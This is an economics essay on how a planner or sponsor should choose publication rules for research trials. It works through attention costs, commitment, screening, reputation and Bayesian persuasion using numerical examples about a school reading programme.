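Under the ex post rule, the researcher runs a modest trial because extra pupils raise her chance of publication only slowly. If the planner refuses to publish noisy trials, she runs a trial about five times as large, and the planner still publishes no result that it would rather withhold. Lowering the cutoff as well adds less than 0.01.

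Frankel and Kasy point out that one of the two promises is harder to keep than the other. Nobody runs a trial that the planner has refused in advance, so the planner never has to turn down a striking result from a small trial. But marginal results from trials of the right size do arrive, and each time the planner must publish something it would rather withhold. In this example, the promise to refuse small trials brings nearly all of the benefit.

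The researcher does worse, with an expected payoff of 0.29 under the ex post rule and zero under the other two. Neither Frankel and Kasy's planner nor Jagadeesan and Viviano's puts any weight on her welfare. A planner who counted her time would ask for a smaller trial than the table suggests.

Precision requirements favor larger trials and the preference for cheaper research favors smaller ones, so the planner must weigh the two together. As long as the researcher expects to gain from taking part, the planner can require a larger trial and she will bear the extra cost. Once her expected gain reaches zero, any further increase in size requires more publications, which take up more attention. The best trial is therefore at least as large as the one that brings her expected gain to zero.

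An approximate formula shows how far beyond. Suppose that research cost has a fixed part c_f, for designing the trial and finding schools, and a part that grows with precision:

k = c_f + c_v/S²

Here c_v is the cost of precision. If k is high enough, nearly all of the study's value reaches the audience, and the net gain is close to R − c·k. If the trial is also much more precise than the prior, R is close to σ₀² − S². The planner then needs to make

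S² + c·c_v/S²

as small as possible. The first term is the uncertainty that the trial leaves, and the second is the attention that the planner must give up to obtain that much precision. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

S² = √(c·c_v)

When attention becomes four times as scarce, the best sampling variance doubles, so the trial should have half as many pupils. The fixed cost doesn't affect the best size because the planner must cover it however large the trial is.

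The formula works well when fixed costs account for most of k. With c_f = 0.6, c_v = 0.02 and c = 0.5, it gives a sampling variance of 0.10, compared with an exact value of about 0.105. If c rises to 0.9, the formula gives 0.13 and the exact value is about 0.145. The formula does badly in the example with no fixed cost, where it gives 0.16 and the best value is 0.095. There, k is only about one half, so an additional publication still brings the audience some useful information and the planner is more willing to pay for precision.

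Jagadeesan and Viviano included this formula as a theorem in an early version of their paper but left it out of the July 2025 draft. The theorem held that the formula becomes accurate as the prior variance grows without limit, which cannot be right in general. When people know almost nothing about a programme, nearly every result surprises them, so the ex post rule publishes nearly everything. The planner then gives up little to get almost any trial with k below 1, and should ask for the largest one the researcher will do. In the example with no fixed cost, the best sampling variance would approach 0.05, a third of the formula's value. The proof also used a bound on the planner's loss that goes in the wrong direction. The formula is still a fair guide to the direction of the effect, because in the examples here the best trial is noisier when attention is scarcer.

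### When the planner does not know the researcher's costs

A planner who knows k can promise exactly enough reward. In practice, the planner deals with many researchers, and each knows her own circumstances better than the planner does. One may already have schools lined up for a trial, while another would have to start from nothing.

If there is only one possible design, the planner cannot tell these researchers apart, because any rule gives them all the same chance of publication. The planner can only choose how many to attract. Suppose that k is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the other numbers are as in the running example. Under the ex post rule, 32 percent of researchers do the trial and the planner gains 0.24 from each of them, or 0.08 on average over all researchers. If the planner lowers the cutoff to 0.80, it publishes 57 percent of results and attracts 57 percent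 of researchers. Its average gain rises to 0.11, because the additional trials more than make up for the smaller gain from each. Most of the researchers who take part would have accepted a smaller chance of publication, but the planner cannot find out which.

The planner can offer a different publication chance for each of two designs and let researchers choose between them. Suppose half of the researchers could do the smaller trial (S² = 1) at a cost of 0.2 or the larger one (S² = 0.25) at 0.45. The other half could do the smaller trial at 0.5, and for them the larger one would cost more than any publication is worth. The planner offers a publication chance of 0.5 for the smaller trial, which just covers the second group's cost. The first group would gain 0.3 from a smaller trial, so the planner must offer them at least 0.75 for a larger one, although they would accept 0.45 if it were the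 only option. The planner's average net gain is then 0.32, compared with 0.25 from publishing only larger trials, at a chance of 0.45, and 0.21 from publishing only smaller ones. A planner who knew each researcher's costs could get 0.36.

Economists call this screening, and they call the extra reward that the first group receives an information rent. Frankel and Kasy cite two papers on screening experimenters whose types only they know, Tetenov's *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016) and Yoder's *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers* (2018). Frankel and Kasy's model has a single researcher whose type is common knowledge, so its rule has one sharp limit on the standard error. They expect that with many types of researcher, the chance of publication would rise more smoothly with precision, as it does between the two trials in the example. Jagadeesan and Viviano note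 that models of approval decisions such as Tetenov's leave out the attention that published findings take up, so their results do not apply directly to a planner with limited space.

A researcher may also know more than the planner about what the trial is likely to find. Suppose she has privately run a pilot of the reading programme, as noisy as the trial, and the planner offers the constrained optimal rule with its cutoff of 0.95. If her pilot gave an estimate of 2, she expects an effect of 1 and puts her chance of publication at 57 percent, so she goes ahead. If it gave an estimate of 0, she puts the chance at 44 percent and gives up. The planner set the cutoff to give her exactly the chance of publication she needed, but before she runs the pilot, there is only about a 35 percent chance that its result will lead her to do the trial.

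The planner loses less from this than it might seem from the number, since the trials that disappear are the ones least likely to change what schools do. But schools that see no result will not know that a researcher looked at the programme and expected a dull answer. To attract that researcher after a disappointing pilot, the planner would have to lower the cutoff to 0.83, and would then publish 56 percent of results from researchers who had run no pilot and needed only 50 percent.

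## The temptation to suppress marginal results

Suppose the planner promises to publish every estimate beyond 0.95 in either direction. The researcher then has an even chance of publication, so she runs the trial, and her estimate turns out to be 1. Publishing it would improve the schools' decisions by only 0.25 but use 0.5 of attention. She has already spent her time on the trial, so the planner would rather withhold the result.

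The planner would also gain by breaking its promise to publish any estimate with an absolute value between 0.95 and 1.41. At 0.95, publication brings a benefit of 0.23, so withholding saves a net 0.27. This saving falls to zero at 1.41 and averages 0.15 over the range. Since 18 percent of trials produce estimates in this range, a planner that withheld them all would save about 0.03 per trial.

A researcher who foresees this puts her chance of publication at 32 percent and declines to run the trial, so the planner ends up with 0 instead of 0.21. Each decision to withhold would have been right for the schools when the planner made it, but because the researcher expects such decisions, the schools get no trial at all.

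If the researcher's k is 0.31, the ex post rule is enough for her, so a binding promise adds nothing. If her k is 0.33, the planner needs to publish only about 1 percent more of the possible results, but without a promise it forgoes a gain of 0.24. Commitment is therefore worth most to the planner when it requires the smallest departure from the ex post rule.

### Rules and discretion

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, described the same conflict in economic policy. They call a policy consistent if the government always makes the best choice given what people have already done, and expects to keep choosing that way. In their two-period example, people act first, partly on what they expect the government to do, and then the government chooses its second-period policy. A consistent government takes people's earlier actions as settled and ignores that those actions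 depended on what people expected it to do now.

Kydland and Prescott show that the consistent policy is the best one only in special cases, such as when people's early actions do not depend on the policy they expect. This holds for a planner who receives the same trials whatever it announces, which is why Frankel and Kasy's Lemma 1 shows no conflict between what such a planner wants before and after it sees a result.

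Their example of patents most closely resembles publication. Once someone has invented a product, the public would gain if everyone could copy it, so a government that judged each invention only after it was made would never grant a patent. Hardly anyone recommends this. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the harm from monopoly. The constrained optimal rule strikes a similar balance by setting the chance of publication instead of the length of a patent.

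The conflict arises even when the government is far-sighted and everyone agrees on what it should aim for. Kydland and Prescott write that it is "hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently". But nothing makes later policymakers consider how their choices affect decisions that people made earlier. The Nobel Prize (2004) background paper on Kydland and Prescott's work calls this a time consistency problem. An editor who takes over a journal while a trial is under way is in the same position as the later policymakers.

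### Promises to refuse and promises to accept

The planner in Frankel and Kasy's appendix promises to refuse noisy trials and to publish some weak findings from trials of the right size. The promise to refuse resembles another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, in which a government would like nobody to build houses on a flood plain. People build there anyway because they know that once the houses exist, the government would want to protect them with dams and levees.

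In Frankel and Kasy's model, the planner has to act only on the promise to publish weak findings. It never has to refuse a striking result from a trial that is too small, because researchers don't run such trials if they are almost certain of refusal. In the earlier example, where a trial costs k = 0.05/S², the planner requires a trial so large that the researcher expects to gain nothing from it. If she thinks there is a little more than one chance in ten that the planner would relent over a striking result, she does better to run a tiny trial with a sampling variance of 3. That trial costs her only 0.02 and has a 16 percent chance of producing a result that the planner would want to publish.

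If such a trial did arrive, the promise to refuse it could be the harder one to keep. The planner loses at most 0.5, the attention a finding takes, by publishing a weak result, but the loss from refusing a striking one has no upper limit. An estimate of 5 from the tiny trial would move the schools' best guess to 1.25, and the planner would give up a net gain of 1.06 by not publishing it.

Real planners probably face this temptation more often than the model implies. Some researchers will misjudge the rule, and others will start a large trial but finish with a small one because schools dropped out. The planner then has to decide whether a trial is noisy because of bad luck or because the researcher tried to get round the limit.

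### Which promise to make

A planner can also remove the temptation by deciding before the result is known. Journals do this with Registered Reports, which they accept based on the research plan. For the reading programme, a promise to publish whatever the trial finds has a net gain of zero, compared with 0.21 for a promise to publish estimates beyond 0.95. The researcher prefers the first promise because it gives her twice the chance of publication she needs, but it means schools have to read about every uninteresting result.

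The difference is much smaller for a study that is both precise and expensive. The larger trial from the previous section has a sampling variance of 0.25 and a research cost of 0.9. Accepting every result in advance gains 0.30, and the best cutoff gains 0.35. The planner has to publish 90 percent of the results anyway, so it gives up little by publishing the rest, and its promise is simple to state and hard to evade.

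A planner who commissions many trials can also promise to publish a fixed share of them. If it promises to publish half of the trials like this one and keeps the right to choose which, it will choose the most surprising half. With many trials, those are the ones with estimates beyond about 0.95, so the planner follows the constrained optimal rule even though it is free to select on results. With only two trials, publishing the more surprising one gains 0.16 per trial, and this gain rises towards 0.21 as the number of trials grows. Outsiders can check the promise by counting trials and publications, without seeing any unpublished result.

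Whatever form the promise takes, the researcher may doubt it. Let r be the probability she gives to the planner keeping its word, and suppose that she otherwise expects the ex post rule. A promised publication chance of p is then worth

r·p + (1 − r)·0.32

to her. For this to reach 0.5, the planner has to promise a chance of about 0.32 + 0.18/r, which is more than the 0.5 that would satisfy a trusting researcher.

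| Probability that the planner keeps its word, r | Chance of publication it must promise | Cutoff | Net gain if it does keep its word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| below 0.27 | impossible | – | 0 |

When r falls below 0.27, the required chance of publication exceeds 1, so the researcher won't do the study even if the planner promises to publish everything. Moderate doubt does little damage, but an honest planner has to publish more dull results to make up for it. The required trust rises quickly with the cost of the research. At k = 0.9, the researcher has to be at least 85 percent sure that the planner is honest.

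### Paying with something other than attention

The planner needs the promise only because publication is the researcher's whole reward. Jagadeesan and Viviano suggest a registry for unsurprising results. The planner follows the ex post rule and lists every other result in the registry, which takes none of the audience's attention but still earns the researcher some credit. Let ρ be what an entry is worth to her as a share of a publication, and P her chance of publication under the ex post rule. She does the study if

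P + ρ(1 − P) ≥ k

which means that ρ must be at least (k − P)/(1 − P). In the running example this is 0.18/0.68, or about 0.27. It is the same number as the minimum level of trust, because in both cases something has to make up for the 68 percent of results that the ex post rule rejects.

Jagadeesan and Viviano's paper gives a different condition, which in this notation is ρ ≥ (k + 1)/P − 1. That comes to 3.7, so an entry in the registry would have to be worth nearly four publications in the journal. The condition does not follow from their expression for the researcher's payoff, given above. It is also too strict, because an entry worth k would cover her cost whatever the trial found, so the reward never needs to exceed k.

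The registry gives the planner the full 0.24 without a promise it would want to break, because it loses nothing by listing a dull result. But an entry must earn about a quarter of the credit of a publication while taking up almost no attention. If each entry took up more than 0.04 of attention without changing any school's decision, the planner would do better with the cutoff promise. Universities could give credit for entries that nobody reads, but it is not obvious that they would value them highly. A less prestigious registry would still help. With ρ at 0.1, the planner would have to promise only a 44 percent chance of publication and would gain 0.23.

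A more familiar substitute is to pay the researcher cash. Let w be the planner's cost, in units of the audience's loss, of paying her an amount she values as much as one publication. The ex post rule leaves her short by 0.18 of a publication's value, so closing the gap costs 0.18w and leaves the planner a net gain of 0.24 − 0.18w. This beats the cutoff promise when w is below 0.15.

A planner whose promises researchers believe can do better still by rewarding them with both publication and cash. Publishing an estimate just under 1.41 wastes almost no attention, so the planner should use that reward before any cash. Lower estimates waste more attention, and the planner should stop publishing them where the waste, c − m², equals w, and pay the rest of the reward in cash. At the cutoff of 0.95 the waste is 0.27, so the planner should use some cash whenever w is below 0.27. If w is above 0.5,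 cash is never the better reward, since publishing even a result that changes nothing wastes only 0.5.

A planner that nobody trusts cannot offer to publish marginal results as a reward, so it must choose between paying cash and having no trial. It should be willing to pay until w reaches about 1.3, almost five times the level at which a trusted planner would stop using money.

Cash also has a timing problem, because after the trial the planner has no more reason to pay than to publish. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, find the same problem with the price of a new drug. If the buyer can set the price when the company asks for approval, the buyer takes the whole benefit, and a company that expects this does no research. A contract or advance payment solves the problem, and courts can enforce a contract for money more easily than a promise about editorial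 judgement. *Reforming research funding* (2025) proposes linking the two rewards by making a study eligible for a grant once a journal has agreed to publish it whatever it finds.

The planner could also delegate the decision to an editor who is not tempted to suppress marginal results. An editor who thinks a publication takes 0.23 of attention, when it takes 0.5, will publish every estimate beyond 0.95 without having promised to. So will an editor who knows it takes 0.5 but values the researcher's satisfaction at 0.27 per publication. Editors who are researchers may have some of this sympathy. Too much would be harmful, since an editor who valued the researcher's satisfaction at 0.5 would publish everything. Delegation works only if the planner cannot overrule the editor once the results are in.

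### Reputation

A planner who deals with one researcher after another has a reason to keep its word even if nothing binds it. Suppose one trial comes up at a time, and the planner gives the next trial a weight of δ relative to the present one, the trial after that a weight of δ², and so on. If it ever withholds a marginal result, no researcher believes it again and all its future gains disappear. The planner keeps its promise, even for the dullest result it has promised to publish, if

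largest saving from breaking the promise ≤ net gain per trial × δ/(1 − δ)

| Research cost k | Net gain per trial | Largest saving from breaking the promise once | Lowest δ at which the planner keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.91 |

Reputation works least well for expensive research, because the planner then has to publish results that are almost worthless to the audience and loses little if the trials stop.

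The table also assumes that everyone hears about a broken promise. The researcher knows her own estimate and can see that the planner withheld it, but other researchers would have to rely on her account. If only one breach in five becomes known, the lowest δ at k = 0.5 rises from 0.56 to 0.86.

McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, uses this kind of argument to justify his assumption that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can commit to a standard. Because the agency handles a great many drugs, going back on an agreed standard for one would hurt it when companies tested the next. A large journal, with hundreds of submissions a year, can give the next study nearly as much weight as the present one. An editor near the end of a term has less to lose from breaking the journal's standard, unless the journal's owners care about its reputation and can see what the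 editor is doing.

Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, study a sender who reports to a long series of audiences and relies on reputation alone to make the reports credible. A patient sender does as well as one who commits to a rule in advance only if others can monitor the reports perfectly and the best rule assigns one report to each piece of evidence. The cutoff of 0.95 meets the second condition, but a rule that published some results by lottery would not, because a planner could withhold an awkward result and claim that the lottery had excluded it.

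The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, adds that the contents of the public record matter. If the record is a complete history of past accuracy, the sender often has to undergo punishments that lower its payoff, even when monitoring is perfect. With coarse summary statistics, the sender can be credible without such losses. This result does not automatically carry over to the planner, who wants to reassure researchers rather than persuade an audience, but it suggests that the share of commissioned trials the planner has published could be a better basis for its reputation than a case-by-case history.

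### Who should have the power to commit

So far only the planner has been able to commit to a rule. Henry and Ottaviani ask what happens when the researcher, the party that judges her work, or neither can commit. In their model, a drug company pays for and carries out research continuously, and a regulator sees each result as it comes in. Both start with the same belief about the chance that the drug is good, and the results raise or lower this belief. The company wants approval whether or not the drug is good, while the regulator gains from approving a good drug and loses from approving a bad one. If the belief falls far enough, the company stops the research.

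If the company can apply only once and the regulator must answer yes or no, the company applies as soon as the regulator is just willing to approve. The regulator then gains nothing on average from the research. If neither side can commit, the regulator can ask for more evidence, and it usually will, since it does not pay for the research. The company then faces a higher standard and abandons unpromising drugs sooner.

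The regulator does better by announcing in advance a lower standard than it would otherwise insist on. A small reduction from the standard it would have chosen does it almost no harm, and the benefit is larger because the company now continues after bad news that would have made it stop. The same reasoning supports the lower cutoff for the reading programme, and it creates the same temptation. The best standard to announce rises with the initial belief in the drug, so if research goes well, the regulator would like to raise the standard.

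The regulator's promise is easier to keep than the planner's. The announced standard is always high enough that the regulator prefers approval to rejection once the company meets it. The regulator is then tempted only to wait for more evidence, and the company can respond by refusing to do more research. That may be why an earlier version of McClellan's paper could show that his optimal rule survives even if the regulator cannot commit to it. A planner with a marginal result would rather reject it outright, and the researcher cannot respond by withholding research because the trial is already over.

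The company in McClellan's model can walk away at any time, so a promise that satisfies it at the start may not be enough later. The regulator keeps the standard fixed until bad results are about to make the company quit. It then lowers the standard just enough to keep the research going and never raises it again. If the evidence gets bad enough, it lets the company stop. Long trials therefore end in more mistaken approvals than short ones. If the company could leave only at the beginning, a single fixed standard would be best. In the reading programme, the equivalent would be a planner who lowered its cutoff after a disappointing interim report, much as it would have to for the researcher with a disappointing pilot.

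In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the regulator and the company are both better off when the regulator commits, since the company then faces an easier standard. In the running example, the researcher expects to gain nothing whether or not the planner commits, and the planner gets the whole benefit of commitment.

The regulator is not always the right party to hold the power. Henry and Ottaviani judge each arrangement by the sum of the regulator's and the company's payoffs. When research is free and nobody minds delay, a regulator that can commit learns the truth and makes no mistakes. Once research is costly enough, society does better if the company has the authority, because a regulator that ignores the company's costs and profits demands too much evidence. The planner in the running example ignores the researcher in the same way. If the planner promised to publish everything, the researcher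 would expect a surplus of half a publication. If society valued the researcher's benefit from a publication at more than 0.43, this surplus would outweigh the 0.21 that schools gain from the cutoff rule.

A regulator that counts the cost of research may want to commit to a stricter standard than it would later apply. This happens when the price of the drug is high and the company would otherwise test too much. For an unpromising drug, the best standard can be so strict that no trial begins. Henry and Ottaviani compare this with the American requirement that companies get permission before testing a drug on people. The FDA received 1,410 such applications in 2013 and put 8.9 percent of them on hold, though it later authorised half of those. They also cite a newspaper report that about a thousand trials of cancer immunotherapy were under way in 2017, so many that researchers had trouble finding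 patients.

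## Planners who want a particular decision: Bayesian persuasion

Many of the bodies that pay for research want a particular decision, unlike a planner that only wants schools to choose well. A drug company funds trials in the hope that doctors will prescribe its drug. The British government had a stake in Troubled Families. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) cite an estimate that drug companies were spending over $14 billion a year on clinical trials, and ask whether such spending makes sense if the audience is rational and knows what the sponsor wants.

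A sponsor can get its preferred decision more often than it would if the audience knew the truth, provided it commits to a publication rule before it knows the results. This holds even when the audience allows fully for the sponsor's motives.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In their leading example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 0.3. The judge minds convicting the innocent as much as acquitting the guilty, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gains 1 from a conviction and nothing from an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs the investigation, deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the results.

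Kamenica and Gentzkow call the investigation a signal, which gives the probability of each possible finding for a guilty defendant and for an innocent one. The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and she convicts 30 percent of the time if the investigation always reveals whether the defendant is guilty.

Bayes' rule places only one limit on what the prosecutor can achieve. A finding may raise or lower the judge's belief, but her beliefs after the various findings, weighted by how often each finding occurs, must average to the prior of 0.3. The converse also holds: for any set of beliefs that averages to the prior, some signal produces it. The prosecutor can therefore choose the judge's beliefs first and work out the investigation afterwards, in four steps:

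1. He writes his payoff as a function of the judge's belief in guilt. It is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more.
2. He draws straight lines between points on this graph. The height of a line above the prior is his average payoff if the judge ends up with one of the two beliefs at its ends.
3. He looks for the highest line above the prior. The highest lines together form the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. Here it rises from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5 and stays at 1 from there on, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6.
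4. He reads off the beliefs at the ends of that line, which are 0 and 0.5. For these to average 0.3, the judge must end up at 0.5 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4.

The signal then follows from Bayes' rule run backwards:

chance of a finding in a state = belief in that state after the finding × overall chance of the finding / prior belief in that state

The best investigation incriminates a guilty defendant with probability 0.5 × 0.6/0.3 = 1 and an innocent one with probability 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7. It clears the other innocent defendants. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants despite knowing that only 30 percent are guilty.

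The judge gains nothing from the investigation. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right 70 percent of the time. After the investigation she is right about all of the 40 percent she acquits and half of the 60 percent she convicts, which is also 70 percent. Kamenica and Gentzkow show more generally that when the audience takes the action the sponsor likes least, it is certain that the action is right. If any doubt remained, the sponsor could have used it to induce a preferred action more often. When the audience takes an action the sponsor prefers, it is normally indifferent between that action and another.

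### Silence in place of the incriminating finding

The same numbers can be used for a publication rule. Suppose an agency wants schools to adopt a programme that works with probability 0.3. Schools will adopt it if they think the chance that it works is at least 0.5. The agency has commissioned a trial that will show for certain whether the programme works, and schools know about the trial.

The agency commits to publish a bad result with probability 4/7 and to publish nothing otherwise. It therefore publishes nothing about the programmes that work, which are 30 percent of the total, or about three sevenths of the programmes that fail, which are another 30 percent. A school that hears nothing puts the chance that the programme works at 0.5 and adopts it, so schools adopt 60 percent of programmes.

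The agency never publishes a success. A published success would convince schools completely, but they will adopt a programme that is just as likely to fail as to work. Each success the agency leaves unpublished therefore lets it hide one failure and still have schools adopt both programmes. If it published the success, schools would no longer adopt the failing programme.

The scheme fails if the agency cannot commit to it. If schools adopted programmes without published results, the agency would hide every bad result. An unpublished programme would then have at most a 0.3 chance of success, too low for schools to adopt it. The agency therefore publishes its successes, as the unravelling argument predicts, and schools adopt only the 30 percent of programmes that trials have shown to work.

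The scheme also needs schools to be fairly sure that a trial took place. The agency also has nothing to publish about programmes without a trial, and only 30 percent of those work. If q is again the chance of a trial, the programmes with no published result include all the working ones, which are 0.3 of all programmes, and failing ones that make up at least 0.7 × (1 − q) of all programmes. Schools will adopt after silence only if q is at least 4/7. At q = 0.5 the agency does better by publishing its successes, and schools then adopt 15 percent of programmes. That may be one reason why sponsors advertise their successes and never rely on silence.

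How much the agency reveals depends on how hard schools are to convince.

| Chance of success that schools require | Share of programmes adopted | Chance that the agency publishes a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0 |

Schools that are keener on the programme, and so closer to the agency's view, learn less about it. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that, in general, closer agreement can make the sponsor's best signal either more or less informative.

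These figures assume that schools adopt when they are indifferent. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that with finitely many states and actions, the sponsor's payoff almost never depends on this assumption. In this example, the agency can publish failures slightly more often. If it publishes them with probability 0.6, schools put the chance of success after silence at 0.52, so they strictly prefer to adopt, and adoption falls only to 58 percent.

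### What a publication rule cannot do

A publication rule is a restricted kind of signal. The prosecutor designs his investigation from scratch, but a planner with a finished study can only publish the result or withhold it. Schools therefore either learn the exact result or join the one group that hears nothing. This restriction does not hurt the agency in the adoption example, because the agency wants only one group of uncertain schools.

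*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) describes a head of state who wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is good or bad with equal probability. The firm invests 2 if it believes the chance of a good economy is at least 3/4, 1 if it believes the chance is at least 1/4 but below 3/4, and nothing otherwise. The leader's best signal is a central bank report with two equally likely messages. After one, the firm believes the chance of a good economy is 3/4, and after the other, 1/4. The firm therefore invests 1.5 on average.

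Now suppose the leader has a study that reveals the state of the economy, and she can only publish or withhold it. If she withholds every good result and a third of the bad ones, silence leads the firm to believe the economy is good with probability 3/4. The firm then makes a large investment two thirds of the time and none otherwise, so investment averages 1.33. She could instead use silence to create a belief of 1/4, which also gives 1.33. She cannot do both, because silence can create only one belief, and no other publication rule does better.

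A planner can avoid this limit by issuing ratings instead of reports, because it can then sort results into as many groups as it likes. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention schools that choose a coarse grading policy and agencies that choose a scoring procedure for hospitals. The EEF's list of promising programmes would also work as a rating for a school that read the list but not the reports.

### From shared aims to opposed ones

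The envelope also shows that an earlier result holds for any decision: an aligned planner should publish everything if attention is free. At any belief, this planner's payoff is the payoff the audience expects from its best action. The expected payoff from each action is a straight line in the belief, and the payoff from the best action follows whichever line is highest, so it can only bend upwards. The highest chord therefore joins the two certain beliefs, which the audience reaches when the planner publishes everything. A prosecutor who shared the judge's aims would expect a payoff of 1 if he revealed everything, and 0.7 if the judge acquitted everyone.

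Kamenica and Gentzkow use a lobbying example to study partial agreement. A politician wants her policy a to match the state θ. The lobbyist's ideal policy is αθ + (1 − α)b, where b is a fixed target of his own and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far his ideal moves with the evidence. Both suffer squared-error loss, so the politician sets a equal to her best guess m. If we expand the lobbyist's expected loss and drop the terms that no signal can change, what remains of his payoff is

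(2α − 1) · (average of m²)

The target b drops out because it multiplies the average of m, which Bayes' rule fixes at the prior mean. The lobbyist does best to reveal everything if α is above 1/2, however extreme his target, and to commission nothing if α is below 1/2.

In the running example, suppose the planner has the lobbyist's aims, schools adjust by degrees, and each publication has an attention cost c, which the planner bears. The planner then wants to maximise (2α − 1) times the average of m², less c for each publication. This is the aligned planner's problem with a publication cost of c/(2α − 1). At α = 0.75 and c = 0.5 that cost is 1, so the cutoff for the estimate rises from 1.41 to 2 in both directions, and the planner publishes less often without favouring either direction.

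The planner still needs to commit to a rule in advance, because its target affects which results it wants to publish once it has seen them. If b is 1 and schools respond to silence by staying at 0, the planner would like to publish estimates above 1.24 and hide those between −3.24 and 0. But the rule it announced requires it to publish an estimate of −2.5, which it would rather hide. If the audience is naive, the lopsided rule that hides such estimates is also the best one to choose in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry, which their lobbying model does not predict. They suggest that in such cases the audience may not be fully rational, the sponsor may be unable to commit, or its aims may be more complicated.

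### Audiences that act on their best guess

Trials report estimates on a continuous scale, which makes it impractical to draw an envelope over every possible belief. If the audience cares only about its best guess, one can draw the envelope over best guesses instead. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this method correctly identifies whether the sponsor can gain at all, but can overstate how much. In their example, the state is −1, 0 or 1, the audience's action equals its best guess, and the sponsor's payoff is the square of that action. The envelope over best guesses gives a payoff of 1, but the sponsor cannot reach it if the state is sometimes 0, because no honest signal can then convince the audience every time that the state is 1 or −1.

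Piotr Dworczak and Giorgio Martini (2019) gave a way to prove that a rule is optimal in this case. Each best guess the audience can form is an average over a group of results, so the guesses can't be more spread out than they would be under full disclosure. A rule is optimal if there is a convex curve that never falls below the sponsor's payoff, touches it at every best guess the rule produces, and has the same average under the rule as under full disclosure.

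In the running example, suppose an agency wants schools to adopt the reading programme, which costs enough that schools adopt it only if their best guess of its effect is at least 0.5. If the agency published every estimate, schools would adopt when X was 1 or more, which happens 24 percent of the time. If it instead published only estimates below −0.21, schools' best guess when nothing was published would be the average effect across all estimates above −0.21, which is 0.5. Schools would then adopt whenever nothing was published, which happens 56 percent of the time.

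No signal gives a higher chance of adoption than the agency's rule. The proof uses a curve that is 0 for best guesses below −0.10 (the best guess after an estimate of −0.21) and then rises in a straight line through 1 at a best guess of 0.5. The agency's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5, so the curve never falls below it, and the chance of adoption under any signal is at most the curve's average height. Because the curve is convex, pooling results cannot raise its average height, which is therefore largest under full disclosure, at 0.56. The chance of adoption under the agency's rule is also 0.56.

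Schools that follow the agency's rule gain nothing on average, because when they adopt, the programme's expected benefit only equals its cost. Full publication would gain them 0.10 on average, before accounting for the attention it requires.

### Which programmes to lump together

Persuasion works in these examples because every school requires the same chance of success before it adopts. If the required chances were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of schools that adopted would equal their common belief that the programme works. That belief averages 0.3 under any publication rule, so the agency could not gain by hiding results about a single kind of programme.

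A planner can still gain if it values some programmes more than others. Luis Rayo and Ilya Segal (2010) studied a sponsor with many prospects. Each prospect has a value to the audience and, if the audience accepts it, a value to the sponsor. The value of the audience's alternative is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the probability that the audience accepts a prospect equals the value it expects from that prospect.

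Suppose that an agency has two programmes, and each is equally likely to be the one on offer. The first is worth 1 to the agency and 0.2 to schools, and the second is worth 0.2 to the agency and 0.8 to schools. If schools can tell which one is on offer, the agency expects 0.5 × (1 × 0.2) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.18. If they cannot, they accept half the time, and the agency's average value per acceptance is 0.6, so it expects 0.30. In general, lumping two equally likely prospects together changes the sponsor's payoff by

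−¼ × (difference in value to the sponsor) × (difference in value to the audience)

with both differences taken in the same order. Lumping pays when the two sides rank the prospects differently. When one prospect is better for both, the sponsor should let the audience tell them apart. If the first programme were worth 0.8 to schools and the second only 0.2, disclosure would give the agency 0.42 and lumping 0.30.

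An agency whose favourite programme is of little use to schools would like schools to be unable to tell it apart from programmes they want. A publication rule lets the agency mix programmes together in only one group, those whose results it doesn't publish. It would need ratings or labels to create several separate groups.

### If the announced rule may not hold

The 60 percent adoption rate depends on schools believing that the agency will publish failures whenever its rule requires it. The aligned planner is tempted to suppress marginal results that would waste a little attention, but this agency loses an adoption with every failure it publishes, and it must publish failures on 40 percent of programmes.

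In Lipnowski and colleagues' model of weak institutions, the sponsor announces a reporting rule, and the institution follows it with a known probability. Otherwise the sponsor sees the state and chooses the message, and the audience cannot tell which has happened. We can apply this to the agency by taking χ as the probability that its rule holds and assuming that it otherwise publishes its successes and hides its failures. Silence then persuades schools only if the probability of a success withheld under the rule, 0.3χ, is at least the probability of a failure hidden outside it, 0.7 × (1 − χ). This requires χ to be at least 0.7.

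| Probability χ that the rule holds | Chance of publishing a failure under the rule | Share of programmes adopted | Adopted programmes that work, minus those that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| below 0.7 | 1 (and all successes too) | 0.30 | 0.30 |

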